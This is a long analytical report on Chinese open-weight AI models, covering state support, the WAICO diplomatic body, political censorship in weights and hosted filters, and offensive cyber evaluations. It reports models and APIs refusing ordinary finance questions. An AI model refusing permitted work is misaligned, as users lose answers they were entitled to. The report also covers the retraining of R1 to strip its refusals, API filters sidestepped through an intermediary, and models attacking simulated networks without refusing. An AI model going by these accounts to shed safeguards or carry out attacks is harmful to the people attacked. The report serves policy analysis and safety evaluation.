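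Luong connects state support with a rise in the number of Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, using data from Epoch AI. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period without a comparable state programme. China's total grew much faster in percentage terms, but the United States added more models (409 compared with 305), so these counts alone don't show that state support caused China's growth. One heading in Luong's paper describes "State-Directed Open AI", while the introduction leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it.

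Events after April partly contradicted ChinaTalk, since Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu all published new weights. But the new revenue-sharing licences and Alibaba's return to a closed flagship fit the commercial explanation well. Private investors also put billions of dollars into Moonshot and DeepSeek in the meantime, so both companies were less short of money than ChinaTalk had assumed.

Kotasthane and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two accounts. They found no evidence that the government was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, but they think the worldwide response to R1 showed officials how useful open models could be, and that Beijing then supported a trend it had not started. The dates are consistent with this. Chinese support for open source in general is decades old, but the "AI+" plan, with its specific promises to open-source AI communities, came seven months after R1.

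Webster sees the Chinese government as responsible for letting open-weight releases go ahead, even if companies make them for their own reasons. The government could stop a company from publishing weights whenever it wanted. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable.

The Chinese government seems to encourage open release and benefit from it rather than direct it, leaving the choice mostly to the companies. Alibaba and ByteDance have both kept top models closed, and none of these writers reports any official pressure on either company to release them.

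## How does China use open models in its diplomacy with developing countries?

The Chinese government offers open AI models to developing countries as a kind of aid. Since 2023 it has written support for open source into several diplomatic texts, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation in Shanghai to widen access to AI. Anyone can already download the models, though, so what diplomacy can add is mainly training, computing power and common rules.

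### From principles to an action plan

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, the government asks all countries to give development and security equal weight, share AI knowledge, make AI technology open source, and help developing countries close the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. The initiative is a list of principles and comes with no money or targets.

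In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on AI "capacity-building". The term covers the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, but this one lets Chinese diplomats present their own programmes as carrying out a UN decision. China announced the first of these programmes that September, an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan "for Good and for All". The Party-run newspaper Global Times described it as a way of advancing the resolution's measures.

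China published a progress report on that plan in October 2026. China News Service's *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry summary in which access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. The ministry wants to supply models, data and training together on an open-source basis.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) calls AI "an international public good" and is more specific about open source than the 2023 initiative. In it, the government proposes international open-source communities with their own safety guidelines, but it supports the free flow only of non-sensitive technology. China could therefore withhold a powerful model as sensitive without breaking the promise. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that adopted the plan that China was willing to "intensify open source initiatives" with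 other countries, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China also proposed a new international body at the conference.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping spoke at that year's conference. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No country had formally announced before then that it would join.

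The organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting an "open-source ecosystem", according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). RCC is a telecoms body of former Soviet states, six of which signed. None of these functions requires China or its companies to publish a model.

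Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 30 and 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the countries in the UN. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running (Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

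Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed more than a decade ago. In both cases, they argue, China created an institution to help developing countries before the United States offered an alternative. The bank provides loans, while WAICO mainly provides access to models, which Cheung and Wang note China has already made available.

This is also a weakness for WAICO, because non-members can download Qwen as easily as members can, whereas a bank can refuse to lend to countries that haven't joined. WAICO therefore has to offer its members something else, such as training or a say in technical standards. Draft Chinese export rules would also make some exports to members easier. The bank also attracted richer countries. Its 57 founders included Britain, Germany and France, whereas WAICO began without the United States or any European Union country.

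Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology had not been particularly successful. She thought this offer was more attractive than most, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made by institutions they didn't help build. But she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that it was gaining support. The eight later signers whose names are known include more developing countries, but no major Western economy.

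UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more welcoming. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that in Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone.

### Promises and results

China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, published another plan during the July 2026 conference. In *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, 2026), the commission promises to encourage the sharing of general-purpose models, basic algorithms and software tools, and to support countries that adapt open models to local needs. It also promises affordable computing services for developing countries, but the plan doesn't state how much computing power China will provide, who will pay for it or when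 it will be available.

Xi's pledges at the conference were easier to measure. China is to provide 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, and develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries (Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries*, 2026). The training offer is fairly small. If every place went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get

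5,000 ÷ 5 years ÷ 37 countries ≈ 27 places a year.

Representatives of 37 countries attended a training workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), and China had held a similar workshop in Shanghai two years earlier. Attendance doesn't show whether the participants later used what they learned.

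The regional centres seem to be at an earlier stage. In the November People's Daily article *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作*, Wan Zhe (2026), a researcher at Beijing Normal University, was still urging China to build them faster. Wan also wrote of an open-source zone for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, as still to be built.

The clearest case involving computing power is in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced in August 2026 that Huawei and the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek would help expand the country's supercomputing capacity. Brazil's national research network will carry out the project, and the machines will be in the state of Rio de Janeiro, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

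The models are the part of China's offer that countries can use now, but companies released them for their own reasons, mostly before WAICO existed. The government can take credit for allowing the releases, but it can't promise more unless it is willing to tell companies what to publish. In June 2026, an official said at a briefing that China had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models", according to China Daily (2026). At the time, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's largest models were closed.

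### Singapore, Uganda and Brazil

The best-known national model built on Chinese weights is Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released in late 2025. Several Southeast Asian languages have little text online, so training a large model from scratch on the region's languages alone would be difficult. AI Singapore instead adapted an Alibaba model that was trained on 36 trillion tokens and already covered 119 languages. Leslie Teo, who is in charge of AI products at AI Singapore, told People's Daily that the work with Alibaba was a milestone in making AI more representative of Southeast Asia.

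Uganda is more typical of the countries Chinese diplomats have in mind than Singapore, which is rich. In 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, published two models called Sunflower, based on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Sunbird reported that they outperformed all other models at comprehension in most of Uganda's languages. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 28 gigabytes, so it can run on a single data-centre chip, and a hospital or ministry could keep it on its own premises.

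Neither project had to wait for the organisation in Shanghai, because AI Singapore worked directly with a company and Sunbird could start from published model files. Both cases support the claim that open weights help countries with neglected languages, but they are stronger evidence that the models are useful than that China's diplomacy is effective.

In Brazil the government is much more involved, and open weights are harder to find. A May 2025 memorandum covered joint training of language models, according to Forum Macao's *Agreements between Brazil and China seek AI and digital economy cooperation* (2025). Two months later the two countries agreed on an AI application centre whose goals included "providing open-source services" (Lingua Sinica's *China Signs AI Cooperation Pact with Brazil*). In April 2026 Brazil's science ministry and its state data-processing company signed an agreement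 with iFlytek. The minister wanted to develop the technology jointly and ensure that knowledge was passed on to Brazil (Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity*, 2026). The August partnership also includes new Portuguese-language models. It isn't clear that Brazil will receive their weights, so these deals show demand for Chinese AI in general.

Claims about wider adoption are mostly vague. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told an internet conference in November 2026 that only open source could make AI widespread. Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), which covered the conference, adds that Qwen is helping developers in Africa and Latin America overcome language barriers, but it doesn't name any projects. Cheung and Wang also describe quick adoption in both regions without giving examples. Download counts can't confirm these claims because they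 don't show what people do with a model.

### "Using technology to carry rules"

Cheung and Wang summarise a paper that law professor Zhang Huibin wrote with Xu Lei. Zhang expects open-weight models to bring China influence as well as goodwill. Zhang calls the models a "digital public good" and argues that countries which adopt them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and expects it to last longer and persuade more people than trying to export the rules by themselves.

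The idea is plausible for some kinds of rules. A ministry that builds its services on Qwen and then has to write safety requirements for AI suppliers might copy Chinese tests, because its own system already passes them and Chinese engineers can explain them. WAICO would give officials a place to agree on such requirements, since harmonising standards is one of its functions. Wan also wants countries to recognise each other's standards, and opposes using standards to shut others out.

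But Zhang's argument is a prediction, and Cheung and Wang give no example of a country that adopted a Chinese rule because it used a Chinese model. Weights also come with fewer technical standards than a telephone network or a railway. Many Chinese models run on foreign open-source software, and developers usually download them from an American website. DeepSeek adopted an American convention to spread its model, making its API compatible with OpenAI's so that customers could switch without rewriting their programs.

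Zhang's reasoning also fits awkwardly with what Chinese diplomats tell other governments. In October 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country had the right to the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development" (Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026). A country with that independence could use the model without following the rules.

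### How much dependence do open weights create?

Recipients choose Chinese models mostly because they cost little, adapt well to local languages and run on local servers. These reasons apply to open-weight models from any country. AI Singapore, for example, has also built versions of SEA-LION on two American open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It could switch models because it kept its regional training data and the skill to use it, which were the hardest things to replace.

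Open weights also give a government more freedom than a rented service would, because the government can keep its copy of the model, alter it and hire any company to run it. This is a strong objection to the idea that free models will tie developing countries to China.

The objection is weaker over several years because model weights go out of date. Sunbird can keep using Qwen3 indefinitely, but it can't afford to train a much stronger base model, so it depends on Alibaba or a competitor to publish the next one. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make the world dependent on its technology, particularly while cheap, open American models are lacking. Better American open models would reduce that dependence more than any rule a recipient could adopt.

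Kotasthane and colleagues, at an Indian think tank, worry more about what countries buy to run the models. Free models create demand for data centres, electricity and chips. China is strong in energy equipment and infrastructure, and controls over 80 percent of every stage of solar-panel manufacturing. A ministry can download a different model, but replacing a supercomputer takes years and a new budget. On this view, Brazil's deal with Huawei may create more dependence than Singapore's use of Qwen. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use both American and Chinese technology, avoid being locked into either, and develop its own skills in applications, industrial data and fine-tuning.

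Politics may also limit the appeal of China's offer. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks the offer will appeal to countries that fear exclusion from the AI economy, but doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity above its own political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model using its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though it fits China's official position on respecting local cultures.

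### Advice about misuse

Chinese officials warn recipient countries about misuse, but in general terms. In its 2023 initiative, the government asks countries to work together against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. When the Chinese embassy presented the 2025 action plan in the Maldives, the summary on archive.mv included risk assessment, emergency response and "traceability systems to prevent misuse". The planning commission's 2026 plan adds open-source safety guidelines and the sharing of information about cyber threats. A separate AI ethics plan calls for stricter precautions where the risks are higher, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

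Much of this is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. Neither Alibaba nor a recipient government can trace what someone in Malé does with a private copy of Qwen, unless the user runs it on a service that keeps records. The planning commission's text doesn't list the abilities developers should test before release or give users the test results. Safety guidelines for open-source communities would be more useful if they included both.

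Chinese experts leave much of the work of assessing risks to the countries that receive the models. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, said at the November conference that developing countries should set up ways to assess risks even if they have little computing power. Wan wants each country to design assessments and regulatory tools suited to its stage of development. This approach respects their sovereignty, but a government that needs a free model because it can't train one will often lack the specialists to test whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. China could help by including such testing in its 5,000 training places, or by paying for shared tests through WAICO. The 2025 memorandum with Brazil at least provides for talks between the two governments on security risks.

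## What happens to political censorship once the weights are released?

Chinese companies censor their AI models in two ways. They train a model to avoid certain political answers, which changes its weights, and they run filters on the servers that host it for the public. People who download the weights get the trained behaviour but not the filters, and further training can alter that behaviour.

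### Training and filters

Developers teach a model political caution much as they teach it to refuse requests for bomb recipes, by training it on the kind of answer they want. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) describes the result in DeepSeek-R1. On sensitive Chinese topics, the model skips its usual written reasoning and mostly gives a stock answer that praises China. Less often, it refuses. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

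Filters work outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied them at five companies in March 2025. They put 80 questions to each chatbot in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeated each question five times and recorded what the servers sent to the browser. A filter could act when the question arrived, after the model had searched the web, or while the model was writing its answer. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the browser showed a warning about inappropriate content instead.

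Baidu's chatbot blocked 76 percent of the Simplified Chinese questions at least once, Kimi 49 percent, DeepSeek 38 percent, Qwen 30 percent and ByteDance's Doubao 6 percent. The English figures were slightly lower for every service. The study counted only blocks by filters, not refusals the models were trained to give, so Doubao may have refused more questions than its figure suggests. Filters on questions were very consistent, even when the team tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so they also affect users outside mainland China. Filters on answers were much less predictable, probably because a model words its answer differently each time.

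Companies also filter the APIs they sell to programmers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 sensitive topics in Chinese to DeepSeek's API, which returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk" for some of them. Ablove and colleagues note that the open-weight versions of these models do not have these filters.

### The 2023 rules and the content standard

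The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, summarises the most relevant articles. Under Article 4, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, before publicly launching a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 21 refers to existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws for penalties.

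By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that the file a company has to submit includes its rules for vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff reportedly also test the model.

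TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published more detailed security requirements in May 2025, with 31 criteria for a model's output, and core socialist values come first. One of the sample test questions accompanying the standard is about when someone could use the concept of human rights to destabilise a country. The only sample question on biological weapons is about accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them. Colville and colleagues conclude that the regulator is mainly concerned with information that could cause social unrest.

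The CAC also checks services after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the start-up Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the cybersecurity company 360 had improved its detection of politically sensitive material.

### Does a developer have to file before publishing weights?

A company that publishes only a model's weights probably doesn't need government approval first. The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts those that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Pan and Xu write that the government must approve all Chinese models before release, but the filing duty they describe in Article 17 applies to services, and they mention no separate procedure for weights. The exemption isn't certain, because a regulator could argue that a model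 on a Chinese download site is itself a service to the public.

The question makes little practical difference to the largest developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run public chatbots in China, so they need a model that can pass the CAC's tests anyway. Keeping a second version without the political training for foreign users would cost extra and might cause trouble at home. According to the leaked Liang transcript, DeepSeek runs the same model it publishes. Colville and colleagues also report that most of the models China exports have been filed with the CAC or are fine-tuned versions of filed models.

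The Measures cover much less once a model has been downloaded. A company in China that offers the model to the public becomes a service provider and takes on the same duties as the developer. Those duties don't apply to a factory that uses the model only for its own engineers, or to a company serving customers in Brazil. People can still break other Chinese laws with what they write.

### What R1's weights contain

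Naseh and colleagues wanted to separate Chinese political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They collected questions about topics that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet and removed any that at least one of three American models treated as harmful. They kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 percent by design, so it doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general.

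In a second, more informative test, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics without first checking how R1 would respond. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and over 90 percent of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation, which led to a famine.

The team also gave the original 10,030 questions to other DeepSeek models, including the small ones distilled from R1.

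| Model | Parameters | Share of questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 100% (by design) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 13.4% |
| R1 distilled into Llama | 70 billion | 0.15% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 0.30% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 0.29% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 0.26% |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the small models. Few of them can have contained censored answers, but a small number would have been enough to teach the models to censor. When the researchers added 30 stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It did about as well as before on mathematics and science tests.

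The table counts only refusals and stock answers, so it misses slanted ones. Colville and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model would discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square but followed the official line on Tibet. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese weights, and found some official messaging in all of them. They asked each model only a few questions, so their qualitative study is better for finding examples of this messaging than for measuring how common it is.

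Developers can also tighten censorship from one version to the next. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, found that DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 gave more official slogans and answered in less depth than the previous version.

### One model, several ways to reach it

The clearest way to separate the effects of training from those of filters is to send the same questions to the same model on different servers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) did this with R1 in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They sent 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon, and six other systems. They then used software to convert each answer into numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each system's answers were, on average, from those of the other systems. R1's answers stood out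 on DeepSeek's service but not on Amazon's.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-total censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in the weights. The two teams used different questions, and a host's settings can change how a model behaves. The distance measure may also be less sensitive than counting refusals and stock answers directly. Naseh and colleagues give better evidence that the weights contain censorship, and the comparison with Amazon suggests that DeepSeek's own service adds more.

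Moonshot's models show the effect of filters more clearly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the company's API rejected 20 finance questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Such refusals were rare, but they can inconvenience analysts who only want to know about a company's accounts.

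More recent models are still censored at both layers, the API and the model itself. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with requests based on harmless political claims and with requests based on criticisms of China found in Western news and human-rights reports. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash had no such block, but its compliance fell from 96 percent on the harmless claims to 18 percent on the critical ones. For 10 of the 19 models tested, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

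Released weights can give more censored answers than the developer's own service. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to Kimi K2 Thinking on Hugging Face, where it had no internet access, and on Moonshot's international website, where it could search. The Hugging Face version kept close to Chinese government positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religion. The website version sometimes gave balanced answers that drew on Human Rights Watch and American government sources. On other questions, it began to answer and then stopped with a refusal. A model that can search may find other views before a filter stops it, whereas a model without search has to rely on its training.

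### Answers in Chinese and in English

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested whether three DeepSeek models and four American ones repeated official Chinese narratives. It used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models.

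The ratio makes the gap sound more dramatic than the underlying figures do. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The US government also has an interest in the result. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

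CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a different, larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Naseh and colleagues found a different pattern in R1, which censored 99.6 percent of their English questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

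Some of the difference between languages comes from the text that models learn from. Chinese state media publish a great deal, and censors delete much of what contradicts them, so American models also pick up some of state media's views. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune, in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's positions when users wrote to them in Chinese instead of English. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examines Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from Nvidia, which Chinese content rules don't bind. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but only 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and 0.03 in English.

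To find out how much regulation contributes to refusals, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and Baichuan 60 percent, while no American model refused more than 3 percent. A model's country of origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which should not happen if the Chinese models were just worse or had seen less text about politics. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the 2023 Measures took effect, refused only 10 percent of the time, though its academic origins might explain that. Pan and Xu warn that none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals. They used the companies' APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the models themselves.

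### Perplexity's retrained R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further to remove its political censorship and published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions and found no refusals or stock answers. They also report that, in Perplexity's tests, the model reasoned about as well as the original. Perplexity had therefore removed the visible censorship without needing DeepSeek's permission or building its own model.

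The new answers weren't always accurate. In one, Perplexity's model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Naseh and colleagues had also gotten fuller answers out of the original R1, and they asked two OpenAI models whether those or Perplexity's were more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58 percent of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5 percent of the time. These judgments could be wrong, but they suggest that removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make its answers reliable.

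Many volunteers publish "uncensored" versions of Chinese models, but *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that removing a model's refusals leaves its bias about Taiwan in place. A company that wants a model for factory manuals has little reason to pay for thorough retraining. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 and received government grants for its work on AI. When Colville and colleagues asked that model in Japanese about human-rights abuses in Xinjiang, it wrote in one answer that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

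Releasing the weights can therefore spread official Chinese views abroad, which the government may see as a benefit. CAISI's low scores in English and Spanish suggest that most foreign users will rarely see those views.

### Why would a censoring state allow this?

Foreign observers have often predicted that the Communist Party would stop open releases because dissidents could use the models against it. Webster thinks this is unlikely. He offers his explanation as a hypothesis, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

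His main argument is that a dissident may be able to write anything with a private model, but to organise other people he has to use online platforms that check identities and monitor users. Ablove and colleagues note that even Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number, which in mainland China is tied to an identity card. Webster adds that released models have some political restrictions built in, and that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He argues that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would endanger the Party with or without AI.

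Chinese models' refusals fit his emphasis on organisation. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes experiments on ten models using requests that differed only in a few details. Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when an activity took place in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful activities in support of the government.

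Webster's points about hardware and trained discipline are weaker. The smallest distilled R1 model has 1.5 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it takes up

1.5 billion × 2 bytes = 3 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary laptop, where the model can run unobserved. It censored only 0.26 percent of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had chosen because the full R1 censored all of them. Some of the models that are easiest to run in private are thus among the least censored. Meinhardt and colleagues count "bedroom tinkerers" among those who can modify open models.

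Cheung and Wang point out that once people alter the files and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they go. Gu Lingyun raised the same worry at the court roundtable in May 2026, despite describing open weights there as a matter of sovereignty.

This is a good objection to the idea that the state can watch how people use open models, but it doesn't show that such use threatens the Party. A small model on a laptop makes more factual mistakes than a large one and has no information about this week's protest unless someone provides it. The person running it probably already knew there was something to look for. Pan and Xu argue that censorship does the most harm to people who know little about politics and ask a chatbot for basic facts. Those people are more likely to use an official app, where training and filters both still censor answers.

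A private model could help someone reword a banned message hundreds of times to get it past a platform's filters. But the accounts posting it would still be tied to real names, so the police could look for the person even if they never found the model. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely than dissent to turn officials against open release.

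## What do tests show about the misuse risk of Chinese open-weight models?

Testers have studied hacking more than any other kind of misuse. In results published in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos 5, a closed American model from June, did so in 2 of 10. Kimi refused none of the tasks. There is much less evidence about biological weapons.

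Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how often it refuses harmful requests. A weak model isn't dangerous just because it rarely refuses them.

### Hacking ability in mid-2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Chinese models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with no security training to that of someone with ten or more years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

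AISI also built "The Last Ones", the simulated company network in which Kimi K3 averaged step 17 of 32. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and that Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

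The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody defended the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. AISI put the price of one long run at about $85 for either Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, though extra runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

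### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders because it was so good at building attacks. Two months later, reports began to compare GLM-5.2 with it. The Verge reported that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in some bug-finding, according to Ainauten's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security problems and finding flaws.

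CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model well behind Mythos Preview. Its results differ from Semgrep's and Graphistry's largely because the testers set different tasks. Semgrep and Graphistry mostly tested whether a model could find or investigate a flaw. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's main tests, gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs it, which shows where the flaw is. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code.

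The table gives ExploitBench scores. CAISI measured GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The scores for Kimi K3 and the best American models come from the joint British and American test, as *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, as *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports.

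| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% |
| Best American models, July 2026 (average) | closed | 76.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the testers used different set-ups. The joint test, for example, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent. But the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is far too large to be explained by different set-ups. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still failed to exploit any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

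*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 often scouted a target or made a first break-in, but it didn't complete any of the long attacks.

GLM-5.2 may therefore have found some bugs about as well as Mythos did, but it was much worse at turning them into attacks. This made it less useful to unskilled criminals. Skilled attackers can write the attack code themselves, so they might only need help finding bugs.

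### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers soon narrowed the gap in building attacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. Its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's and close to Mythos Preview's. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent.
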